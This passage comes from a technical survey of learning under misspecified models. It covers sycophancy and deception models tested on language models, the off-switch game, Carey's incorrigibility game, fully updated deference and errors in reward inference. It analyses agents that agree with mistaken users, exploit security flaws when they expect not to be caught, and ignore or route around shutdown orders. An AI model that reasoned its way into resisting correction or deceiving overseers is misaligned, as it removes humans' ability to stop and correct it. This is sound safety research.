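The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the seller charges the low price 35 times out of 36. The best-fitting demand is then 40 − 3.33 × price, and the seller expects revenue of 66.7 at either price. The misspecification costs little here, since the average revenue is 66.7 and the best possible is 68.

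### When learning converges

The definition of equilibrium doesn't guarantee that an agent will reach one. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study whether it will by tracking how often the agent has taken each action so far. They prove that the posterior eventually concentrates on the hypotheses that are closest, or nearly closest, to the truth given these frequencies, even if the frequencies never settle.

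After t periods, one more action changes the shares by only about 1/t, so in the long run they move almost smoothly towards the action that currently looks best. A generalized differential equation describes their path. When the seller's low-price share is below 35/36, the low price looks better and the share rises. When it is above 35/36, the high price looks better and the share falls. The share therefore converges to 35/36, although the seller never stops switching prices.

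The share of time the agent spends on each action does not always converge. In another example by Esponda and colleagues, an agent chooses among three actions. Each action raises a different measurement, but the agent believes its actions have no effect on any of them. In the only equilibrium, the agent takes each action a third of the time. If the shares differ at all from this, they move further away, and the agent ends up favouring each action in turn. Since the shares move by only 1/t in period t, each cycle through the actions takes longer than the last by a roughly constant factor.

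Convergence is easier to guarantee if the agent is learning a single number, θ. Suppose every mixture of actions has a unique closest model and only finitely many values of θ can occur in equilibrium. Under a further mild condition, the agent's belief converges to one of these values with probability 1.

The actions converge too if higher beliefs lead to higher actions and higher actions lead to higher beliefs, provided that each single-action equilibrium remains optimal under slightly different beliefs. An example is a buyer who doesn't realise that better goods have higher asking prices. If she bids low, she gets only poor goods, concludes that quality is low and continues to bid low. There may be several such equilibria, and the theory does not generally predict which one the agent will reach.

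### A wrong prior over a limited number of steps

These results describe what happens in the long run, but many agents act only a few times. In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) study this case using bandit problems. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. A news site faces such a problem when it recommends articles to a new visitor, who may leave after a few clicks.

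A common method is Thompson sampling, which draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and takes the action that is best under it. Suppose that the true environment is a random draw from one prior, but the agent uses another. Write ε for the total variation distance between the two priors, H for the number of steps, and B for the largest possible difference between the average rewards of two options. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the agent's expected total reward differs from that of an agent with the right prior by at most

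2H²εB

H is squared because it enters the bound twice. On average, the wrong prior changes the probabilities of the agent's next action by at most 2ε at each step, so the chance that it has changed an action by the end is at most 2Hε. Once the agents' histories differ, their total rewards can differ by as much as HB.

With ε = 0.001 and B = 1, the bound is 0.2 over ten steps and 20 over a hundred. At 500 steps it reaches 500, the largest loss possible, so it gives no information. Simchowitz and colleagues show that no bound of this kind can be better by more than a constant factor, because the loss for some pairs of priors comes close to the bound. The result also covers methods that draw several hypotheses at each step, but the bound grows with the number of draws.

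Over a very long horizon, a wrong prior matters less if it gives the true environment some probability, which researchers call a "grain of truth". The agent should then eventually learn the best policy. The clinic's prior has no grain of truth because it excludes all curves. The agent loses 1.25 per patient while it stays at dose 0, so its total loss grows without limit.

### A model of sycophancy and deception

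Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use the same theory to explain undesirable behaviour in language models, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In their model, an agent either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects them, then receives a reward of 0 or 1. The agent assumes that agreeing earns a reward of 1 with probability θ and correcting does so with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent a world in which users usually reward both.

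If agreeing really earns a reward with probability s and correcting with probability h, and the agent agrees a share π of the time, the closest model is

θ* = πs + (1 − π)(1 − h)

The agent prefers to agree when θ* is above one half. This leads to four kinds of behaviour:

| Reward for agreeing, s | Reward for correcting, h | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| above 1/2 | below 1/2 | agrees |
| below 1/2 | above 1/2 | corrects |
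| above 1/2 | above 1/2 | either, depending on how it starts |
| below 1/2 | below 1/2 | keeps switching |

Suppose that agreeing with the user earns a reward 60% of the time (s = 0.6) and correcting the user earns one 90% of the time (h = 0.9). An agent that always agrees learns θ* = 0.6, concludes that correcting would earn a reward only 40% of the time, and continues to agree. An agent that knew the true probabilities would correct the user. Xu and colleagues conclude that, for an agent that learns this way, honesty must earn a reward more than half the time and agreement less than half. It isn't enough to make honesty more rewarding than agreement. They apply the same mathematics to hallucination by replacing agreement with fluent falsehood.

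For an agent that keeps switching actions, they use Berk–Nash rationalizability, a weaker concept that Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2025. It starts with all possible actions and keeps only those that would be optimal under a best-fitting belief for some mixture of them, then repeats this with the remaining actions until no more are removed. Under suitable conditions, any action the agent keeps returning to survives. When both rewards are rare, neither action is an equilibrium by itself, but both survive. There is still a mixed equilibrium, in which the agent agrees a quarter of the time when, for example, s = 0.2 and h = 0.4.

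In the model of deception, an agent can report a security flaw for a guaranteed reward of 10, or exploit it for a reward of 100 if the agent isn't caught and −100 if it is. Exploiting has the higher expected reward only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. The agent considers only a limited range of values for this chance. If the whole range lies below 45%, the agent always exploits the flaw, even if it is caught every time, because its estimate can only rise to the top of the range. If the whole range lies above 45%, it always reports. If the range includes values on both sides, an agent that reports never learns the true chance, so its behaviour depends on what it happens to believe.

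### Tests on six language models

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on models from six families: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They included the last ten questions, actions and rewards in each prompt instead of retraining the models.

In the sycophancy experiment, a user stated something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the model had to either agree or correct the user. Its instructions were to maximise a user satisfaction score. The researchers tried 100 combinations of the two reward probabilities, with ten runs of 50 steps for each.

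The results followed the predicted pattern. The typical rate of agreement was near zero when only corrections usually earned a reward, and close to 100% when only agreement did. When both usually earned a reward, the rate varied widely, and some runs became stuck on agreement. The models switched between the two most often when both rewards were rare.

In the deception experiment, the researchers used three prompts to set the model's beliefs. The overconfident version exploited the flaw almost every time, even when it was certain to be caught. The pessimistic version almost never exploited it, even when there was no risk. A third version, with beliefs on both sides of the threshold, exploited it less often as the risk rose, but often did not stop completely when the risk exceeded 45%.

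The deception experiment is weak evidence about how language models learn, because the prompts dictated the result. The overconfident model was told to put the risk of being caught below 10% and to update this estimate rarely, "even after failures". With the third prompt, the model had to calculate the observed frequency of being caught and keep its estimate between 10% and 60%. The experiment shows that the models followed such instructions despite contrary evidence.

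The sycophancy experiment is more informative because its prompt didn't specify a belief about which action users reward. But an agent with no beliefs could produce a similar pattern by repeating any action that earns a reward and switching after any that does not. It would switch about 69% of the time with reward probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, and 10% of the time with 0.9 for both. A learner that tracks the two rewards separately could also get stuck on agreement because it never tries anything else. Xu and colleagues compare their results with the predictions for an agent that already knows the true probabilities, so they cannot tell a wrong model class from too little exploration.

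They also assume, citing earlier theoretical work, that language models learn from a prompt in a roughly Bayesian way, but they do not test this. In their model, every reward for agreeing lowers the expected reward for correcting, so a researcher could test the assumption by showing a language model only rewards for agreement and asking it to estimate both probabilities. Even a positive result would concern learning within a prompt, whereas the sycophancy that the theory is meant to explain comes from training, which changes the language model's weights.

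Xu and colleagues recommend building agents that cannot represent dangerously optimistic beliefs. This works in the deception model when payoffs are fixed, but the risk below which exploiting is worthwhile depends on the payoffs. If a successful exploit were worth 10,000 instead of 100, that threshold would be 98.9%. An agent that can only represent risks from 90% to 100% could then choose to exploit.

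### When exploration helps

One remedy is to make the agent occasionally try other actions. This works if the model class contains the truth and the agent merely lacks data. In the deception game, suppose that the true chance of being caught is 20% and the agent considers values from 10% to 60% possible. If it starts out believing 50%, it reports every flaw and never learns that it is wrong. A few trials would correct the belief, although the agent would then start exploiting flaws, which its designers may not want. If the agent considers only values above 90% possible, no number of trials could bring its estimate down to 20%.

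When the model class is wrong, the amount of exploration can matter. In the sycophancy model with rewards of 0.6 for agreement and 0.9 for correction, the agent stops preferring agreement only if it corrects users more than 20% of the time. If it corrects them 10% of the time, θ* is 0.55, and it keeps preferring agreement even though corrections earn more.

In the dose example, no amount of random exploration over the full range corrects the agent's belief that dose 0 is best. If a tenth of patients receive a random dose between 0 and 10 and the rest receive dose 0, the slope settles at about −0.51. If all patients receive random doses, it settles at −1.

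Restricting exploration to safe doses raises the average benefit, but it also leads the agent to give dose 10 again. Suppose that, whenever the line slopes downwards, the agent gives the next patient a random dose between 0 and 1. These patients have an average benefit of about 0.43, compared with 0 at dose 0. But the benefit rises over this range, so the new data gradually raise the slope, which the trial at dose 10 had made negative. After about 1,390 patients the slope becomes positive, and the agent gives someone dose 10 again. In the long run, about one patient in 1,490 gets this dose. These patients hardly lower the average, but each has a benefit of −10, and the agent never learns to avoid the dose permanently.

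Esponda and Pouzo give an example in which the agent regularly takes both possible actions and still draws the wrong conclusion. An instructor praises or criticises a student's first performance and then watches a second one. The two performances are independent, so her comments have no effect. But she ignores regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good or bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. If she praises every above-average performance and criticises the rest, students improve by an average of 0.8 standard deviations after criticism and decline by the same amount after praise. She concludes that criticism works and begins to criticise good performances too. If a misleading comment lowers her utility by two points for every point by which the first performance differed from the average, she ends up criticising about 81% of performances.

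The worker who fitted a straight line to her tax bills avoided this problem because all her data came from incomes near her own. The clinic could do something similar by discarding its old records, fitting a line only to doses close to the current one, and moving the dose a small step in the direction in which the line rises. The true slope at dose x is 1 − 0.4x, so the clinic would raise the dose from 1 to 2.5 and stop there. This works because the benefit has a single peak. If there were several, the clinic could stop at a lower one.

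The other solution is to add a term in x² to the model. The 100 noise-free records then determine the curve exactly, and the agent chooses dose 2.5 without trying dose 10 on anyone. If individual results varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate of the x² coefficient (−0.2) would have a standard error of about 0.13. Exploration would then be useful, because a few trials slightly above dose 1 would improve the estimate without putting a patient at serious risk.

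## Deference to humans when the true reward is not among the hypotheses

The clinic's agent was wrong about the effects of its doses but had no uncertainty about its objective. Designers often can't write down what a human wants, so one proposal is to leave the agent uncertain about it. The agent assigns probabilities to reward hypotheses, which are candidates for what the human wants, and updates them using the human's behaviour. It should then accept correction, because a human who stops it probably has information it lacks. This argument depends on the true reward being among the hypotheses.

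### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns the proposal into a simple game. A robot has a plan worth U to a human, and only the human knows U. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch. The robot aims to maximize the payoff, which is U if the plan goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't.

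A rational human allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting leads to a payoff of max(U, 0). Whatever U is, this is at least U and at least 0. The same must hold for the averages, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without waiting. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. Waiting improves on acting at once by the average loss that the human would prevent.

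Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. A robot is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and it believes the value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, Alice says yes with probability 0.6, and the average value is then 30, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, the robot only slightly prefers to ask, since asking is worth 40.5 and booking at once is worth 40.

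The result rests on several assumptions:

- The human knows U and decides accordingly. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.
- Asking is free, and the game has only one round.
- The robot has no other way to learn about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might otherwise disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.
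- The robot's initial belief is the distribution that U really comes from. In particular, the true reward has positive prior probability.

### When every hypothesis approves the plan

Suppose the last assumption fails and every reward hypothesis gives the plan a positive value, although the plan's true value is negative. Then max(U, 0) equals U under each hypothesis, and the robot sees no benefit in waiting. If it also thinks the human presses the switch by mistake with probability ε, waiting is worth only (1 − ε)E[U], and the robot prefers to act at once.

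An order to stop doesn't help either. Under every hypothesis the order is a mistake, with the same probability ε, so Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | stop) = P(θ) × ε / Σ P(θ′) × ε = P(θ)

The robot's beliefs do not change, even if the human repeats the order a thousand times. If the robot assumed that humans never make mistakes, the order would have probability zero under every hypothesis, and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero.

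### Carey's game

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, builds a game in which this happens because of a programming error. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent's formula has a 10% chance of containing a sign error, in which case it reads 2 + 52θ. The human recommends an action, and the agent assumes she recommends the best one, apart from a less than 1% chance that she picks at random.

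| Agent's formula | θ | Share of cases | Value of the risky action by that formula | True value | Best the human can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0 | 45% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| correct | 1 | 45% | −50 | −50 | 1 |
| sign error | 0 | 5% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| sign error | 1 | 5% | 54 | −50 | −50 |

With the sign error, the risky action looks better than the safe one for both values of θ, so no recommendation can change the agent's choice. The last row contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The rows sum to −1.05, so the human loses on average whatever she does.

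Carey then adds a state between the risky action and the loss, in which the human can order the agent to shut down, for a payoff of 0. A faulty agent expects a payoff of 2 or 54 from continuing, so it ignores the order and the game still has a negative value.

The result changes if the programmers hard-code the agent to obey shutdown orders. The human can recommend the safe action and, if the agent takes the risky one anyway, order it to shut down. This strategy earns 1 when the formula is correct and 0 when it is not, for an average of 0.9.

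But hard-coding obedience works only if the agent enters the state where the human can order a shutdown. When Carey adds a path around that state, a faulty agent takes it, because it would have to obey a shutdown order and the human might give one that the agent considers a mistake. This brings back the loss of 50 in 5% of cases and makes the expected value negative again.

Carey tries two ways to remove the incentive to avoid the button. The first gives the agent a large reward for shutting down, but then the agent also shuts down when its formula is correct, and the human gets nothing. The second gives the agent, when it shuts down, the reward it would have expected from continuing. The agent then enters the button state if going around it is slightly worse, but avoids it if going around brings a small gain, such as being able to reuse the button's parts.

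The negative total depends on the assumed 10% error rate. By the same arithmetic, the game without hard-coding has a positive value if fewer than about 5.9% of agents are faulty. But even if faulty agents are rare, they still ignore the order, and Carey points out that a shutdown button is meant for cases where everything else has failed.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a different objection that applies even if the programmers have made no mistake. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* starts with an agent that has three equally likely reward hypotheses and begins to act on the first. When the humans reach for the off switch, the agent concludes that the first hypothesis is wrong, which leaves the other two at 50% each.

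Suppose that fully pursuing the right reward is worth 100, that pursuing the wrong one is worth 0, and that the humans would achieve 60 on their own:

| Option | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Guess which of the two is right | 50 |
| Shut down and leave the matter to the humans | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which is right, then pursue it | up to 100 |

With only the first two options, the agent shuts down, as the off-switch game predicts. The third option violates the game's assumption that the agent can learn only by waiting for the human's decision. An agent that expects to learn the answer later therefore has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

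Making the agent's uncertainty about the reward impossible to resolve doesn't solve the problem. If human behaviour carries no information about the reward, the agent has no reason to defer to humans. Once it has learned all it can, it maximises the average reward across the remaining hypotheses, as if that average were a fixed goal.

If the true reward is among the hypotheses and the agent identifies it correctly, the third option is also best for the humans, so losing the ability to shut the agent down does little harm. But if the true reward is missing, the agent can become certain of a wrong hypothesis, as misspecified learners generally do, and it will resist correction both before and after it becomes certain.

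Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that is certain humans want a universe full of paperclips but unsure of the colour. It consults humans about the colour, learns that they like red, and makes red paperclips. Its uncertainty about the colour could never lead it to question whether humans want paperclips at all.

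Russell replied that this requires a prior that gives zero probability to everything humans actually want, which no designer should use. He added that an agent whose final hypothesis was only slightly wrong, so that humans got 99.9% of the possible benefit, would still do far better than humans could on their own. Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen before it is certain. He expects any rule people currently know how to write down to end up far from human values. Alexander sees the central question as whether the agent could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

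Neither side has a proof about realistic agents. Russell's 99.9% also depends on more than the final hypothesis fitting the data well. Bayes' rule selects hypotheses that predict human behaviour, but a hypothesis can predict well in familiar situations and still lead to a terrible action in a new one. The straight line in the dose example fitted the old records almost perfectly, but led the clinic to choose the worst possible dose.

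### Adding the missing reward, or a place for it

The obvious remedy is to widen the prior so that it includes the correct formula. Suppose that Carey's faulty agent gives a probability of 1% to the correct formula and 99% to the one with the sign error, and that the human picks at random 1% of the time. When she recommends the safe action, the probability that the risky one is worth −50 rises from 0.5% to 50%. After this one recommendation, the agent expects about −11 from the risky action and obeys. If it gave the correct formula no probability, no number of recommendations would make it obey.

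This works because someone anticipated the possible error. Carey argues that the agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter to be safe in general, and that exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Programmers would have to use approximations, so they could introduce new errors.

A catch-all hypothesis, "the human wants something not on this list", would avoid the need to think of every error. The statistician George Barnard explained in 1962 that some such provision is needed because probabilities add up to one only if they cover all possibilities, and nobody can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain the data (Error Statistics, *G.A. Barnard*, 2014).

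Like the food inspector's catch-all, this one has no definite likelihood, and it also fails to say how good or bad each action would be. Suppose that the designer of Carey's agent replaces the 1% for the correct formula with 1% for a catch-all:

- If the designer decides that the human recommends the safe action half the time under the catch-all, her recommendation raises its probability to about 50%. If the designer makes this recommendation as rare as under the other hypotheses, the probability stays at 1%.
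- Even at 50%, the agent obeys only if the designer has set the value of the risky action under the catch-all below about −26, assuming that the safe action is still worth 1.

Once the designer has chosen these numbers, the catch-all is an ordinary hypothesis, and the numbers determine how obedient the agent is. The designer could choose numbers that make the agent very cautious, but its obedience would then come from that choice and not from anything the agent had learned about the human.

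Wenmackers and Romeijn's method of leaving the catch-all's probabilities unknown suits a scientist, but an agent has to decide whether to stop before anyone has worked out which hypotheses its list is missing. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* proves that their method lacks the usual guarantee of converging on the true hypothesis, and offers a modified method that has a version of that guarantee.

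There may also be no single true reward to add to the hypotheses. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who may be unable to compare some options, either because her reasoning is limited or because she has several utility functions in mind.

### Modelling human error

Another reply is to give the agent a better model of human mistakes. An agent does need one, since, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so that the human allows a plan with probability

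1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. An order to stop can now change the agent's beliefs, even if every hypothesis approves the plan. If Carey's faulty agent has to decide whether to continue, its two hypotheses value this at 2 and 54. With β = 1, a mistaken order to stop has a probability of about 12% under the first and practically zero under the second. The order therefore convinces the agent that continuing is worth 2. That is still more than 0, so the agent continues and the human loses 50.

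Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any pattern of human error. Let p be the probability that the plan is good, G its average gain if it is good, and L its average loss if it is bad. From their analysis, waiting is better than acting at once if

(1 − p) × P(human stops a bad plan) × L > p × P(human stops a good plan) × G

The left-hand side is the loss that correct orders prevent, and the right-hand side is the gain lost through mistaken ones. If the plan is good under every reward hypothesis, p is 1 and the left-hand side is zero, so waiting is not worthwhile under any model of human error.

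Neth shows that a small chance of a misleading answer can stop a confident agent from deferring, even when its hypotheses include the truth. In the hotel example with values from −10 to 90, suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε. Asking her and then doing as she says is worth 40.5 − 41ε, while booking at once is worth 40, so booking at once is better if ε is above about 1.2%. At 2%, the robot would still be willing to listen, but it would book the hotel even if she said no. The value of information, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use to explain their result, therefore justifies listening to the human but not always obeying her.

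Ignoring a mistaken answer is reasonable if the robot's prior is reasonable. But Neth points out that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and getting the prior right is presumably just as hard.

An agent could also test its model of the human before relying on it. Smitha Milli and colleagues suggest that the agent should obey for a trial period and keep obeying if it has predicted the human's orders badly. Carey describes an agent that would wrongly pass this test because it treats two different actions as the same. When the human always chooses the better action, the agent's predictions look perfect, but after the trial period it always performs the worse one, so it never shuts down if shutting down is the better action.

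### When the human knows less than the agent

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. In 2025, Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption but kept a rational human whose payoffs the agent shares. In their example, an assistant has written code to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

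| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Human has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Human has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best to say yes only if she has version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about code for version 2.0 and runs code for version 1.0 without asking, since the worst that can happen then is a loss of 1. Even a perfectly rational human therefore does better with an assistant that sometimes acts without asking her.

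Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing useful that the human doesn't, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. Moving only partway toward either condition can make the assistant defer less. In another version of the example, the human at first knows only whether she has version 1 or version 2, and the assistant always asks. When she also learns whether she has 1.0 or 1.1, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking.

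In these examples the assistant has the correct payoffs, so the human benefits when it doesn't ask. Suppose instead that running code for version 1.0 on version 2.0 really loses 20, and the human knows this but the assistant still believes it loses 1. If the assistant follows the policy it considers best, the average payoff is −3. If it always asked, the human could refuse every time and get 0.

### Whether deference can be guaranteed

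Neth also questions whether an agent will want to learn about human preferences. The theorem that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives special weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to learn, because evidence can mislead. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should allow that it may update incorrectly.

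Neth concludes that proving an agent will defer requires strong assumptions that may not hold for real agents. Weaker assumptions cover more agents, but little can be proved from them. Even a low failure rate may be too high, since an agent that refuses to stop just once could do irreversible harm. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still makes deference conditional on calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

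Carey's alternative is a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even if the agent's prior and reward function are wrong. The agent must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and Carey leaves open how to design such an agent. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) tries to create the right incentives with a small set of fixed reward functions, and proves that they are sufficient in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. One concerns keeping the off switch working. The agent applies this function using its own beliefs about the world, so those beliefs must at least include the possibility that its plan would disable the switch.

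## How much reward inference loses under wrong assumptions, and what reduces the loss

Carey's faulty agent had a sign error in its reward formula. An agent that infers rewards from behaviour also depends on assumptions about the human, and some mistakes in these cost far more than others. Most such agents use a general version of the choice model from the off-switch game, known as Boltzmann rationality. The human picks option c from a set C with probability

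exp(k × r(c)) / Σ exp(k × r(c′))

where r(c) is the value of c under a given reward hypothesis and the sum runs over all options in C. A human with k = 0 picks at random, and one with a large k nearly always picks the best option. (In the earlier formula, k was 1/β.) The designer has to decide which features the rewards can depend on, what C contains, and whether this rule describes humans at all.

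### A missing feature

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a human who gives orders to a robot that can disobey. Each round offered ten actions, each with ten random features, and an action's reward was a weighted sum of its features. The human knew the weights but chose noisily, with k = 0.5. The robot found the weights that best explained all the orders so far and took the action with the highest reward under those weights.

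With the right features, the robot eventually earned more reward than a blindly obedient one because it learned to ignore the human's mistakes. Extra features made it more obedient, but it still eventually reached the highest possible reward. Missing features made it less obedient than it should have been, and it could earn less than if it had always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

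Suppose a robot has only the prices of ten products. Whatever weight it puts on price, it will rate either the cheapest or the most expensive product best. If the human cares about quality and orders a product priced in between, the robot will always overrule her.

Such orders can also reveal the problem. Milli and colleagues also tested their proposal that the robot first obey for a trial period, here ten rounds. After each order, the robot estimated the weights from that order alone and checked whether it would have chosen the same action. When features were missing, this robot earned more than one without the check, and otherwise it did equally well. But when ten options differ in nine or more features, there are almost always weights that make any given option the best. The check would therefore not detect the missing feature if the robot knew nine of the human's ten.

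Assuming the wrong value of k did not make this robot's choices worse. Only the product of k and the weights affects the choice probabilities, so assuming twice the true k halves the estimated weights and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. A wrong k can change the ranking for a robot that averages over a posterior, because its prior on the weights does not rescale with k.

### A wrong set of options

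A robot can have the right features and still misjudge what the human could have chosen. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she hasn't noticed a cheaper one. Suppose the robot thinks she saw both, the prices differ by 3 dollars, and k is 1 per dollar. If it starts with even odds on whether she likes or dislikes paying more, one purchase moves the odds to 20 to 1 that she likes it, and a second moves them to 400 to 1.

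Freedman and colleagues measured the damage in four simulated grids, where a robot had to reach a goal worth 2 while avoiding lava. The true reward was always among the robot's hypotheses. A simulated human demonstrated the best route in her own set, and the robot interpreted it using a different set. The table shows the average loss compared with a robot that knew the human's set:

| Where the best route was | Robot's assumed set | Average loss |
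|---|---|---|
| In both sets | part of the human's set | 0.04 |
| In both sets | contained the human's set | −0.04 |
| In both sets | partly overlapped it | −0.001 |
| Only in the robot's set | contained the human's set | 0.23 |
| Only in the robot's set | partly overlapped it | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, since the robot often chose an equally good route. But the largest loss in the last row was 24.7. Losses like this occurred when the human had only bad routes to choose from and took the least bad one. The robot believed every alternative had been better, so it concluded that she wanted long routes with a lot of lava.

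The first two rows cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. If the human would choose the same route from either set, swapping the two sets turns a loss into an equal gain. The average loss is therefore zero when each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse. Losses need not cancel if the designer's errors all go in the same direction.

They suggest giving the robot a large set, which makes the last row less likely. The peanut example shows that a large set can still mislead the robot when people overlook good options. Their sets were also mostly random. In one test with a more realistic bias, the human considered only routes that ended at the goal, although the best route ended elsewhere, and the robot lost 0.67.

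### A wrong model of how humans choose

People also make systematic errors, such as caring too little about the future. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that modelling such people as Boltzmann-rational made inference much worse, both in random decision problems and in a driving simulation. Modelling the right kind of irrationality often gave much better results, even with the wrong parameter value, so a rough model of a real bias may be useful.

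Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the human model can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. The squared error in the reward parameters can exceed half its largest possible value, however small the KL divergence between the human and the model. For example, if the actions are steering angles and the data contain a hundred of them, changing the human's probability density only in extremely narrow bands around those angles hardly changes the divergence. But the likelihood depends on the density at exactly those angles, so the same data can lead to a completely different inferred reward.

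This construction requires a human whose quirks happen to match the dataset. Hong and colleagues also prove a reassuring bound for smoother behaviour. Suppose that, as a function of the reward parameters, the log probability of every action curves downwards by at least c in every direction, both for the human and for the model. Then

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where the average is over the situations that the human encounters. Halving the error in the human model therefore halves the bound.

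The constant can be large. If two options differ by one unit of a single feature, with k = 1 and a weight between −3 and 3, the smallest curvature is 0.045. A divergence of 0.01 then allows a squared error of 0.44, or an error of about 0.67 in the weight. If the options do not differ in some feature, the curvature in that direction is zero and there is no bound. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, which included human players of a lunar landing game, small errors in the human model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward.

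Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which wrong models of human behaviour still lead to a usable reward when the learner has unlimited data. They consider two standards for a usable reward, that it has the same best policies as the true reward or that it ranks all policies in the same order. They study Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that humans always act optimally, and causal entropy maximisation, in which humans value both reward and randomness in their own actions.

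| What the learner assumes | Humans for whom the best policies come out right | Humans for whom the whole ranking comes out right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | those who sometimes take every action but take the best ones most often | Boltzmann-rational humans with any k |
| Causal entropy maximisation | no simple description | causal entropy maximisers with any weight on randomness |
| Perfect optimality | none beyond those the model describes | none |

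According to the first row, the standard model tolerates many kinds of noise. But that row excludes anyone who, in even one situation, takes a worse action more often than the best one, and many human biases make people do this.

### How a tiny error can reverse a preference

When actions have delayed consequences, the learner also has to assume a discount factor, which sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, contrary to what they had presumed in 2023.

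Suppose that a human can accept or decline an offer with one consequence now, worth a, and another a step later, worth b. If her discount factor is 0.95, her choice depends only on a + 0.95b. The true values are −20 and 20, so the offer is worth −1 and, with k = 1, she accepts it only 27% of the time. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.96 looks for values with

a + 0.96b = −1

The values 191 and −200 fit perfectly, but with the correct discount factor they make the offer worth +1, so an agent using them would accept it on her behalf. If the learner assumed a discount factor of 0.951, the values 1,901 and −2,000 would also fit perfectly and lead the agent to accept.

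Skalse and Abate measure such errors on a scale from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. They prove that, for all the standard models of human behaviour, the error has no guaranteed upper bound below 0.5 if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about the probabilities of an action's outcomes. If the human's behaviour can differ from the model in any way, however slightly, there is no guaranteed bound below 1.

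They also object to Hong and colleagues' measure of error, the distance between reward parameters. Multiplying every reward by 100 moves the parameters a long way but changes no decision, while changing 0.01 to −0.01 hardly moves them but reverses every preference. Their own scale, however, ignores the size of rewards, so misreading even a very weak preference counts as a maximal error.

These theorems show that a bad reward can fit the data, but they don't show that a learner will choose it. In the example, a learner that prefers small rewards would pick about −0.52 and −0.50, and the offer would still be worth about −1 under the correct discount factor. But the learner would turn down the later payment, which is worth 20, if someone offered it separately. This mistake can occur even when the learner has the right discount factor, because the human's choices reveal only the combined value.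 Skalse and Abate likewise find that none of the standard models guarantees a reward that works after the environment's dynamics change. Restricting the possible rewards could help, but only if the true reward is still among them.

### Learning less from a correction that nothing explains

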